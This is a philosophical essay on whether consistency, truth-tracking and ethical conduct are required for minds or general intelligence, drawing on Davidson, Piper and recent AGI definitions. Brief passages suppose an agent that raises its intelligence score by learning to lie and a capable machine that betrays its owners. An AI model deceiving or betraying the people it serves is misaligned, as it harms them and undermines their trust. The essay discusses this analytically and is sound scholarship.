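# Are logical consistency, unbiased truth-tracking and ethical conduct necessary for a mind or for general intelligence?

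## What it means for a capacity to be constitutive

A capacity is constitutive of mind or general intelligence if a system without it would not count as a mind, or as generally intelligent. Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence researchers both ask which capacities are constitutive and which are only desirable. This section considers three candidates. Logical consistency means holding beliefs that could all be true together. Unbiased truth-tracking means forming and revising beliefs so that they follow the facts or the evidence, without systematically departing from good reasoning. Ethical conduct means acting as morality requires, which is different from knowing what it requires.

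"Mind" here means a system that has beliefs, desires or similar states. Whether such a system is also conscious is a separate question. General intelligence is the ability to acquire and use competence across a wide range of tasks.

One reason to think a mind needs at least logical consistency and unbiased truth-tracking is that we use people's beliefs and desires to predict what they will do. If we say that Anna wants bread and believes the shop is open, we expect her, other things equal, to walk to the shop. If she also believed that the shop was closed, and that bread was both poisonous and not poisonous, we could not tell from this description what she would do. Some philosophers make this link between rationality and prediction part of their account of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from the view that a system has certain beliefs and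 desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The best-known argument for including ethical conduct comes from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who derives moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

People contradict themselves, reason with bias and treat each other badly, yet we don't conclude that they lack minds. Much of this puzzle comes from the word "necessary", which can express several different claims.

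### Four claims in one word

A chess player has to move the pieces by the rules of chess. Someone who slides a rook diagonally whenever he likes is not playing chess. This is a claim about the concept, and it leaves no room for defective cases. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a chemist finds that a metal has atomic number 82. The chemist has not found "defective gold", because the metal is not gold. If consistency were necessary for belief in this way, a person whose apparent beliefs contradicted each other would not be a believer.

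The player also needs oxygen, and someone had to teach her the game. These are causal preconditions, and neither is part of playing chess. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa complain that philosophers often slide from claims about causal preconditions to claims about constitution. They point out that the nerves leading into a muscle make it contract but are not part of the muscle. They add that nobody would have mental images of cars if cars had not been invented, yet the invention is not part of the image. A causal precondition can even disappear while the activity it made possible continues, as when the chess teacher dies and the pupil plays on. Suppose, then, that an animal would soon die if its beliefs about food and predators bore no relation to the facts. That would be a good reason to expect living minds to track the truth to some extent, but it would not show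 that tracking the truth is part of what it is to have a belief.

A chess player should take a checkmate when she can. If she misses it, she is still playing chess, but badly. This requirement is a constitutive standard, meaning that it applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is, and the thing can fail to meet it and still be of that kind. Hanson (2024) argues in *How and When to be a Constitutivist* that the norms of belief are also constitutive standards. The norms she lists include not believing both P and not-P and not believing something out of wishful thinking.

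Hanson's argument rests on an asymmetry. Lack of interest can excuse someone for not forming a belief, but it never excuses a contradictory belief. Someone standing idly at a convention centre might notice that everyone who has come through a certain door had a dog. He has good evidence that the next person will have one too, but if he isn't interested, he does nothing wrong by forming no belief about it. Similarly, a chess player who is required to move her queen breaks no rule if she leaves for a phone call and never returns, but she can make a forbidden knight move only while playing. Hanson infers that the norms of belief govern the activity of considering whether something is so, and bind whoever is engaged in it. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of the asymmetry would undo it. If it holds, anyone with beliefs is subject to a standard of consistency,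 but someone who fails to meet it by contradicting himself still has beliefs.

She thinks moral norms fit the model less well, because people usually can't escape a moral duty by quitting an activity. Korsgaard would reply that no one can opt out of agency. Even if Korsgaard is right, a bad agent could still be an agent.

Finally, some properties usually accompany a capacity without being necessary for it. Most chess players have hands, but chess programs play without them. Such properties are easier to mistake for requirements in the case of general intelligence than in most subjects, because the sample is so small. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, counts only one available instance, the human one, and proposes keeping a property on the list of requirements only if its absence would prevent a system from acquiring and using competence in some non-trivial class of domains.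 For ethical conduct, this means asking which tasks a system would be unable to learn because it behaved badly. That seems the right question, though with a sample of one the answer depends heavily on what people can imagine.

### Having a capacity and exercising it

A sleeping grandmaster still has the ability to play chess. If she plays tired and overlooks a mate in one, she has not lost the ability to see mates in one. The claim that a chess player must see simple mates is therefore false if it means that she sees them in every game, but it may be true if it means only that she must be able to see them.

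In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the claim that large language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the inference from poor performance to missing capacity the "performance–existence fallacy". Children make things up, refuse to defend what they said and walk off in the middle of a conversation, yet nobody doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because humans cannot remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

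The warning is sound for single failures, but Cappelen and Dever go too far when they deny that poor performance is any evidence of incapacity. Failure is stronger evidence when other explanations for it have been ruled out. If a chess player never finds a mate in one, even when she is rested, sober and has an hour on the clock, the natural conclusion is that she can't.

The distinction between having a capacity and exercising it matters most for ethical conduct, because conduct is by definition exercise. Someone who could act well but doesn't has the capacity for ethical conduct but not the conduct itself, so anyone who claims that minds need "morality" has to specify whether they mean the capacity or the conduct. People who evaluate AI systems make much the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

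### A minimum and perfection

A beginner who knows little more than how the pieces move is still playing chess, and nobody plays it perfectly. Similarly, if a mind had to be perfectly consistent, humans would not have minds. The claim that consistency is necessary for a mind could therefore be true only in a weaker form, such as the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's "minimal rationality", which requires a believer to make some of the useful inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies.

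Lindeman thinks a constitutive standard need not bring such a minimum with it, whereas Korsgaard holds something like the view that it always does. On Korsgaard's view, a house with cracks in the walls is a worse house, and with enough cracks it crumbles and stops being a house. An encyclopedia that is too out of date is no longer an encyclopedia, just a compendium of old opinions. Lindeman's counterexample is marriage. There are better and worse spouses, so the kind has standards, but nobody becomes a spouse by being good enough at it, and a bad spouse remains one until a divorce or a death.

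She also has an answer to the example of the crumbling house. Suppose a derelict house gets worse until it falls below whatever minimum quality houses are supposed to need, and at that moment a passing witch conjures a wind that holds it upright. The house is as bad as ever, but it is still standing. Collapse would have ended it, and badness merely tends to cause collapse. The example seemed to show that badness can amount to non-existence only because it conflated a causal connection with a constitutive one.

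Even if consistency is a standard for beliefs, it takes a separate argument to show that a believer must meet it at least a little. The example of Anna and the bread provides one, because below some level of coherence, describing her beliefs no longer helps anyone predict anything. There seems to be no equally simple argument for requiring a minimum of decency.

### Mind and general intelligence as separate targets

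A capacity might be necessary for a mind but not for general intelligence, or the reverse, because a system can apparently have either without much of the other.

Many animals seem to have beliefs about where food is and which way a predator went, but little ability to learn anything far removed from their way of life. An extreme case is the "punctate mind" in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), which can represent, for example, that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. The paper treats this as a different kind of mind from one whose abilities are connected, but it is still a mind, though a very narrow one.

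Conversely, people may agree that a system is capable across a great range of tasks but disagree about whether it believes anything. Large language models, which generate text after training on enormous amounts of it, are the obvious example, since both sides can accept the same exam results. Cappelen and Dever hold that the models have beliefs, desires and plans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention required for words to have literal meaning.

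*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) similarly distinguishes being a digital mind from being intelligent, though its criteria for a digital mind are looser than "has beliefs or desires" because they partly reflect what is likely to shape public views of a system's moral status. An unintelligent system would count as a digital mind if it had a coherent personality and learned from its dealings with the world. A system that gives intelligent answers without stable goals, perception or personality would not qualify strongly.

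The difference affects the three candidates unevenly. The argument from prediction links a degree of coherence to having beliefs, but not directly to breadth. Truth-tracking looks more important for general intelligence, since it is hard to see how a system could become competent in many fields while getting most of them wrong. A narrow mind may also be more easily consistent, because it has fewer beliefs that could conflict.

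### The test by counterexample, and three replies

We can test a claim of necessity by looking for a system that has the target (a mind, or general intelligence) but seems to lack the capacity. One clear case refutes the claim that the capacity is part of the concept. If the claim is only that the capacity usually accompanies the target, the case is an exception, and the claim may still be true. A causal precondition can survive the test if it was needed only earlier, like the chess teacher. Such a case doesn't count against a constitutive standard, just as a blunder doesn't count against the rule that a player should take the mate.

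Cappelen and Dever discuss the same reasoning in reverse, under the name "Game of Lacks". A sceptic says that a language model cannot have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, for instance, argue that models cannot make assertions, because asserting requires being open to sanctions and nothing is good or bad for a model. One reply is to point to something known to have the feature without meeting the supposed requirement. Cappelen and Dever's favourite examples are ordinary people. If ordinary people fail a condition for having a mind, the condition is too strict.

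Someone who wants to keep the requirement can answer a counterexample in three ways.

She can deny that the system has the target, which is fair if she has a reason other than the missing capacity. But if she says that a speaker who contradicts himself has no beliefs, and her only reason is that beliefs have to be consistent, she has assumed what she set out to show.

She can deny that the system lacks the capacity. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a murder. The evidence points to Smith and the murderer must have owned a gun, but someone objects that Smith doesn't own one. If there is a signed confession and the only basis for the objection is that most people in the area are unarmed, the sensible conclusion is that Smith has a gun. If the police have searched the house and the gun shop's records and found nothing, Smith may well be innocent. Cappelen and Dever reason in the first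 way about truth. They reply to critics who say that ChatGPT has no concern for truth that it acquired that aim by training on text whose writers mostly meant to say true things. How convincing this is depends on how firmly one already accepts that ChatGPT understands and answers questions.

Or she can weaken the requirement, so that a mind needs only some consistency, or a commitment to truth that sometimes gives way. One can often respond to the same finding either this way or by denying that the system has the target. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put language models through branching conversations designed to talk them out of commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Some newer models held out longer, but the tested models could still be led to reverse or suspend these commitments. One reader may conclude that the models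 never held these beliefs, and another that they held them weakly.

Weakening a requirement is often right, since the perfect version was never plausible, but it empties the claim if nothing could then fail to meet the requirement. Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking must involve states with their own meaning, independent of social convention, but they left open how much of each state must have such meaning. Andy Clark objected that this qualification made the condition vacuous. They replied that the condition still rules out a process with no such meaning at all, and that they had already used it to exclude the shapes on a Tetris screen. This is a good reply because some people do count what happens on the screen as part of the player's thinking. The condition would be less useful if it excluded only things like pencils, which nobody counts as thinking. It also doesn't help to weaken a requirement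 after each new case by just enough for that case to meet it.

Smolin and Wilder ran into the problem in mathematical form. They asked whether a single number, read as a model's degree of belief, could account for its answers to 16 different prompts about the same case, for example whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. If the number may relate to the answers in any way at all, it can encode any behaviour, and every system would pass. So they required, among other things, that a model become steadily more likely to choose a given option as its supposed belief rises. Under these restrictions, the number inferred from some answers predicted the others well for the most capable models, ranking pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and much less well for weaker ones. The restricted hypothesis can therefore fail, and for some systems it nearly does.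 A good score does not establish at what point a system starts to have beliefs, and a defender of "some consistency" still has to describe a system that would have too little.

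## Four published definitions of general intelligence and what they require

Four definitions of general intelligence, published between 2007 and 2026, are precise enough that we can check whether they require logical consistency, unbiased truth-tracking or ethical conduct. They have quite different starting points, but none names ethical conduct as a requirement, and none requires beliefs to be consistent as such. Each requires some truth-tracking, though they differ on how much and how to measure it.

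### Reward as the only measure

The oldest of the four is a formula. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked at some seventy earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they put this into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sign Σ means adding up 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) for every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's intelligence.

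Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with K = 2 and K = 3, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.325. An agent that earns 0.7 and 1.0 has the same total reward, 1.7, but scores only 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.3, because more of its reward comes from the environment with less weight.

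This sum doesn't include beliefs or morals. If the first agent contradicts itself about something that never affects its choices, its score stays at 0.325. If the contradiction makes it hesitate in the simpler environment and lowers its reward there by 0.1, the score drops to 0.3. If instead it learns to lie, and lying raises its reward in the more complex environment from 0.8 to 0.9, the score rises to 0.3375. The agent doesn't need beliefs at all, since π could be a huge table that lists an action for every possible history. An agent with a high score would therefore be generally intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, but it would not necessarily have a mind.

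Responding to evidence matters a great deal to the score, though. If two environments differ only in which of two levers gives a reward, an agent that ignores what it receives will pull the same lever in both and get nothing in one of them. An agent that tries both levers and sticks with the one that gives a reward does well in both. But the agent doesn't have to start out unbiased. Simple environments count more toward the score, so it gains by expecting its surroundings to be simple before it has seen much of them.

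The lever argument doesn't apply to morality. For any environment that rewards keeping promises, another rewards breaking them, and nothing in the definition makes the first simpler. The formula is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose a more practical measure, which averages a model's performance over tasks and weights each task by how likely it is to come up. They add that an average can mislead, because a system that fails only on trivial tasks can score the same as one that fails only on the hardest, so they also want to know how success declines with difficulty. They see no need to posit an inner trait called intelligence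 behind the performance. On this view too, consistency would matter only if it affected performance.

### Two checklists of human abilities

Two recent definitions build on more than a century of psychological research into the mental abilities behind people's test results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognition, and give each 10 per cent of the total score. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as an AGI.

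Deduction, part of on-the-spot reasoning, is worth 2 per cent and is the closest item on the list to logical consistency. A sample question gives some facts about a group of acquaintances and asks which of them is from Shanghai and has a master's degree. Deduction differs from consistency because someone could reliably solve such puzzles and still hold contradictory beliefs about their own life.

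Avoiding confabulation, which means not making things up when retrieving knowledge, is worth 4 per cent. One sample question is about the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in South Africa, and the right answer is that he never campaigned there.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 27 per cent overall, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and mathematics. Both models got zero for avoiding confabulation and for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since come out, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no other scores on their project page.

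How much a missing ability lowers the total depends on how one combines the scores. A system that could do everything on the list except avoid confabulation would score 96 per cent. If one multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, because it scores zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they advise reporting the whole profile.

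The list of abilities does not include ethical conduct. It does include working out what someone else believes, which is worth 2 per cent, and cognitive empathy, which comes under common sense. Both help with understanding other people, which a swindler also needs to do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. In the proposed test, evaluators give the system a broad range of tasks, ideally ones it cannot have seen in training, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They then calculate, for each faculty,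 what share of those people the system outperforms.

A system compared with people in this way has to reason about as well as they do, which is a much weaker requirement than reasoning without bias. If most adults make some error of reasoning, a system that makes it just as often is still in the middle of the human range.

The entry on reasoning covers deduction, induction, inference to the best explanation, analogy and mathematics. Again, it doesn't cover whether a system's beliefs are consistent with one another. The closest ability is an executive function, the ability to resolve conflicting information and contradictory goals in order to choose an action. Burnell and colleagues also remark that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. This seems inconsistent with their stated aim of looking only at what a system can accomplish, not how. Someone who thinks that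 language models merely match patterns could use the remark to dismiss any score, however high.

They cover truth-tracking more fully, mostly under metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Metacognition includes noticing and correcting errors, judging where information came from, and calibration, which means having the right degree of confidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them happen. Calibration differs from accuracy, since someone who knows very little but is aware of it can be perfectly calibrated.

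The two groups would disagree about a system that makes things up unless it can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that hides the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would rather test a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that a memory test then becomes a test of searching. Looking things up, as people also do, surely helps a system track the truth.

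### Ability and propensity

In the DeepMind list, social cognition includes working out what others think, cooperating, negotiating and following social norms. It also includes persuasion and deception, with a note that these could be harmful in some contexts. So, other things equal, a system that can deceive people would do better on this faculty than one that can't.

Burnell and colleagues class alignment with human values as a "propensity", something a system tends to do, rather than an ability, something it can do. Their other examples of propensities are willingness to take risks and typical ways of solving problems. They say little about why alignment belongs with these, beyond the fact that it affects how a system will behave after release. A likely reason is that skill and conduct have to be tested differently. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at opening locks. You can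 compare their skill by asking each to open one, but to learn about their conduct you would have to watch what they do when nobody has asked them to do anything. The ten faculties are meant to capture skill, so two systems with identical profiles could treat people completely differently.

The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. The list of abilities includes acting in line with social norms, but a person who knows the norms and ignores them doesn't lack any ability. Confabulation is also hard to classify, because a model that invents an answer might be unable to detect gaps in its knowledge, or might detect them and guess anyway. The question about Napoleon can't distinguish between these cases because a model that invents a strategy fails either way. Even scores on tests of plain ability can depend on whether evaluators count cheating as failure.

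Classing alignment as a propensity is a decision about what to measure, not a finding that intelligence and good conduct are independent. Burnell and colleagues still call propensities a critical area of study for decisions about deployment. But someone who wants to include ethical conduct among the abilities still has to find, for instance, a skill that honest people can learn and habitual liars can't.

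### Law, and a sample of one

Both checklists describe human beings, and it isn't obvious why anything else should need the same abilities. Bakshi addresses this problem by requiring each property to pass the necessity test described earlier, be independent of the others, belong to a distinct level of description and have support from at least two research traditions. Bakshi narrows thirty candidates to twenty-three "constraints", including causal reasoning, embodiment, curiosity, error correction and social intelligence, but examines only six in full and describes the other seventeen as candidates that still need more evidence.

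Ethical conduct isn't one of the twenty-three, but law has a large role in the argument. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight properties that rules need to work as law. The rules must be general, public, clear, stable, free of contradiction, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials must apply them as announced. Bakshi infers that an agent can take part in a rule-governed institution, and not merely serve as a tool within it, only if it can reason about these properties, track them and act in accordance with them.

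This is the closest any of the four definitions comes to requiring consistency or good conduct, and the inference looks weak. Fuller's properties are requirements for rules and for the people who make and apply them. A tenant with contradictory beliefs can still sign a lease, even though a legal code shouldn't contradict itself. A cruel law can be clear, public and stable, so obeying it perfectly wouldn't make anyone good. A man who forges contracts has to understand contract law very well to break it. Bakshi's own test requires naming a class of tasks that the forger can't master, and keeping his word doesn't qualify because he could do it but chooses not to.

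Some of the constraints also look more like causal preconditions for intelligence than parts of it. Bakshi lists taking part in the transmission of knowledge between generations as a constraint, and people do learn most of what they know from earlier generations. But a sailor stranded alone on a desert island stops taking part and is still as intelligent as he was before.

A sample of one can refute a claim of necessity, even if it may not be able to support one. People are generally intelligent without perfect consistency, complete freedom from bias or unfailing good conduct, so general intelligence doesn't require any of these. People also differ from one another. A well-educated woman who has been blind from birth would lose most or all of the 10 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues give to vision, but nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence. Their list makes more sense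 as a set of abilities that are together enough for AGI than as a set in which each one is necessary. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

Establishing necessity is harder. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who could still reason logically but made systematically poor decisions after losing access to the bodily signals that normally help people decide. This is good evidence that humans rely on such signals, but it doesn't show that a machine with a different design would have to.

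An argument can avoid this problem if it doesn't depend on how humans happen to work. For example, a system that knows only that barometers fall before storms can't tell whether pushing the needle back up would prevent the storm. For that it needs some assumption about what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the general version of this point, which holds for any system, human or not. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is stronger for causal reasoning than for embodiment or social intelligence. The example of the two levers provides a similar argument for truth-tracking, since no agent, whatever its design, can succeed in both environments while ignoring what happens to it. But that argument supports only a modest amount of truth-tracking, and nobody who proposed the four definitions offers a similar one for ethical conduct.

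### The values inside a definition

Humans are the only example of general intelligence, and they also choose the criteria for judging it. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that people rate species by things humans are good at, such as technology and control over their surroundings. If people instead rated them by how long a species or lineage has lasted, horseshoe crabs, at more than 450 million years, would score about 1,500 times higher than *Homo sapiens*.

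Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find value choices in every definition of AGI. They warn against mistaking these choices for technical ones, though they don't consider the choices themselves a flaw. They see intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is worth having. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out whatever people do well without pay. One proposed test requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other definitions exclude physical tasks.

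The four definitions also involve value choices, including the choice to leave out ethical conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, take their examples from English, and admit that equal weights are only one reasonable option. Even Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of programming language for measuring K, and a different language changes the weights.

One could defend a definition as a common standard that makes no claim to capture what intelligence really is. Two laboratories that agree on the same ten tests can compare their systems even if both think the tests miss something important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that people who say this stick to it. They mention an earlier DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", which began by asking for a common language and went on to argue that the tasks should reflect what people value, including things that are hard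 to quantify. Their complaint about claims to neutrality is fair, but a standard can be useful without being neutral. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says people can call the model Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if they want, and he thinks the point of definitions is to help identify important concepts.

The reply works, but it limits what a definition can prove. If researchers define general intelligence as ten abilities that don't include ethical conduct, then ethical conduct isn't necessary for general intelligence in their sense. Someone else could define general intelligence to require good conduct. A brilliant machine that betrayed its owners would then not qualify, but it would be just as good at chemistry. It is more informative to ask whether a system that contradicts itself, gets facts wrong or treats people badly also does worse at chemistry and the other abilities on the list. People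 with different definitions can investigate that question together.

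## People whose beliefs contradict one another

A person contradicts herself if she says that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals and that whales have no hair. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) asked several hundred Americans about claims like these, and a fair number gave contradictory answers. Nobody doubts that these people have minds, so their answers are good evidence of how much consistency a mind needs.

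### An experiment on whales and mammals

It is hard to show that one person holds conflicting beliefs at the same time, although most of us assume that this sometimes happens. If you ask someone twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, you may get two different answers, but both are guesses. Some psychologists found that the more people believed Princess Diana was murdered, the more they believed she had faked her death. Later research found that almost all of this correlation came from people who reject both theories. Sommer and Lombrozo therefore looked for people who contradict themselves before they have had time to learn anything new, who are reporting beliefs rather than guesses, and who admit the conflict afterwards.

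In Sommer and Lombrozo's first study, 500 adults each answered one of four sets of three questions. Some participants were first asked whether whales have hair, before anything had reminded them that whales are mammals. Others answered the same questions in reverse order, so they reached the one about whales' hair just after a question about mammals in general. Everyone could choose "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo counted anyone who did so as consistent.

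When the order hid the connection, 20.5 per cent of participants contradicted themselves, compared with 8 per cent when the order exposed it. Participants then saw their three answers side by side and could ask to change them. Those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely to want a change. About 70 per cent of everyone who wanted a change picked an answer that was responsible for a contradiction.

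Contradictory answers don't prove contradictory beliefs. People often say that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks don't, probably because they take the first question to be about species of duck. In a second study, 274 people answered one set of questions like the whale set and one like the duck set. Among those who contradicted themselves on a duck-type set, 87 per cent blamed their understanding of the questions and 8 per cent blamed their answers. On the whale-type sets, 56 per cent blamed their understanding and 42 per cent their answers. Some of the 56 per cent may have been saving face, but one can't assume that. The safest figure is 8 per cent, the share of all participants who contradicted themselves on a whale-type set, wanted to revise and said that their original answer was wrong.

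This is a lot for a single set of three questions on familiar topics. An adult has many thousands of beliefs, so almost everyone probably has some that conflict, although the experiment can't establish that. The participants were still intelligible. When a woman says whales have no hair, we know what she means and can guess why she says it. So anyone who thinks minds need consistency has to mean something weaker than perfect consistency.

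### Interpretation and charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection of essays, that only a largely rational creature can have beliefs and desires.

Suppose you meet a man whose language you don't know. To work out what his words mean, you need some idea of what he believes, but his words are much of your evidence for what he believes. Davidson compares this to having more unknowns than equations. The only way to start is to assume he is much like you. You take him to be right about most ordinary things, to want warmth and safety, and to draw the conclusions you would draw. You then allow for differences as you learn more. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, but Davidson thinks we have to make it to understand anyone at all.

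His reason is that a belief's content depends on its relations to other beliefs. We can't say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless she also has many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and turns into water. If she told us that the "ice" was boiling hot, had never been solid and had nothing to do with water, we would conclude that she was using the word for something else.

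Davidson can accept the results about whales. We can say that a participant has contradicted herself about whales only because she agrees with us on nearly everything else about them. He says that small failures of consistency are easy to understand against a background of agreement. If the failures were large, that agreement would be gone, and we would have no grounds for calling anything she said a mistake.

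The argument is about what an interpreter has to assume, so it supports a conclusion about minds only if every mind could be interpreted by someone. Davidson accepts this further premise because he thinks we have no idea of what beliefs and desires are apart from how we interpret people. Someone who thinks beliefs are brain states, which are there to be discovered whether or not anyone can interpret them, has no reason to accept it.

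It is also unclear how much rationality Davidson requires. He once wrote that he could not say what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Yet he later described someone with roughly such preferences. She can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium-sized one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one, and the medium one to the small one, because each time the extra cost is modest. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 more is too much. We can easily understand her and predict which house she will choose from any two. Her inconsistency only stops us from predicting her choice from all three.

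### The divided mind

Davidson was more troubled by people who seem to know that what they believe or do is unreasonable. Normally we explain a belief or an action by giving the person's reasons, which make it look sensible from her point of view. But if we explain an irrational belief this way, we seem to make it rational.

Davidson's simplest example is a young man who believes that he has well-shaped calves only because he wants to have them. The wish causes the belief but is no reason to think it true. Davidson points out that this kind of cause is ordinary between two people. If I want you to come into my garden, I might grow a beautiful flower there. You long to see the flower and come in. My wish caused you to do both, but it wasn't your reason for doing either, and you may never have known about it. Davidson suggests that something similar happens within one person, whose mind has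 parts that are each more consistent than the whole. A state in one part can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. A person can then accept each of two contradictory propositions separately without accepting the contradiction.

Davidson's division of the mind sounds like a story about several little people in one head, and critics have taken it that way. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen answers two objections from the philosopher John Heil, who thinks that the metaphor becomes implausible once spelled out and that other explanations of irrationality can do without it. Davidson had tried to forestall the first objection by saying that the parts overlap, so that the same belief can belong to more than one of them, and that they need not be agents.

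Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), objects that dividing the mind is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, the view that a belief has its content only through its relations to other beliefs. There is certainly a tension, and Davidson admits that charity and division conflict. But I don't need two stocks of beliefs about ice to deceive myself about my calves. If the parts share most of their beliefs, each can keep the background that gives its beliefs their content. The objection would be decisive against a mind whose parts shared few beliefs.

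A divided mind doesn't seem necessary to explain the contradictions about whales. Sommer and Lombrozo point out that if the compartments of memory correspond to topics, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in the same one, and people should have noticed the conflict. If each belief has its own compartment, the idea of compartments explains nothing. They think we should expect inconsistency by default, and that people correct it only when the conflicting beliefs come to mind together. This fits the effect of changing the order of the questions.

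Davidson tells a story about himself that fits it too. He once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton by mistake. He believed he was at home, so when the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it was kind of her. He noticed that the furniture was in different places and decided that his wife had moved it. Then he saw that much of it was new, and finally that the whole room was a mirror image of his own. By his own standards he should have considered another explanation much earlier. He didn't because he had failed to put the evidence together, not because one part of him was hiding something from the rest.

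### Piper's Kantian argument

Davidson's argument depends on whether an interpreter can understand someone. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Reason in the Structure of the Self*, instead follows Kant in treating freedom from contradiction as a condition of having any coherent experience of the world.

To recognise something as a pencil, Piper says, I have to group it with things that share some property and tell it apart from things that lack it. If one of my concepts both applied and failed to apply to the same thing, I could do neither. So the concepts I use to make sense of things at any one moment must not contradict themselves or one another. Piper calls this horizontal consistency. She also requires vertical consistency, which concerns more general concepts. If I recognise the pencil as three-dimensional, and three-dimensional things as having length, I must also recognise the pencil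 as having length. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the book that contains the chapter, she concludes that an agent who isn't rational even in this minimal sense "cannot make sense of the world at all".

One might object that this kind of rationality requires much less than the kind people usually argue about. Piper replies that its requirements are the familiar rules of logic, applied to concepts as well as whole statements.

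The participants who denied that whales have hair seem vertically inconsistent, because they recognised whales as mammals and mammals as having hair, but didn't recognise whales as having hair. Piper could reply that they weren't, because her requirement covers only the concepts a person is using at that moment, and only the connections the person treats as part of the concept. A participant might not have been thinking of mammals when she answered the question about hair, or might regard hair as something mammals merely happen to have. But then the requirement is easier to satisfy than it first seemed, and it permits a lot of ordinary inconsistency.

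I am least convinced by Piper's step from a single contradictory concept to a general breakdown. She argues that if I could neither identify one thing with others nor distinguish it from them, I couldn't identify the others either. But someone who is confused about whether a tomato is a fruit can still tell a tomato from a bicycle. Her argument works much better for someone whose concepts are all contradictory, since that person would presumably recognise nothing. Piper herself concludes only that all normal human agents are rational to some degree.

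Piper illustrates the view with a friend she calls Joan, who was reading in bed one night in Massachusetts when the bed tipped sharply upwards. Joan didn't remember this until some days later, when she heard on a weather report that there had been an earthquake at that moment. Joan thought she had forgotten the event because she couldn't explain it. Piper thinks Joan never consciously experienced it, because she lacked a more general concept to bring it under. The story can't show which of them is right, and Joan's difficulty was that she lacked a concept, not that she contradicted herself.

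### Some inferences, but not all

Both arguments support a minimum of consistency but leave its level open. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) tries to specify that minimum. He starts from the fact illustrated by the example of Anna and the bread, that we can predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, and asks how rational a creature has to be for such predictions to work.

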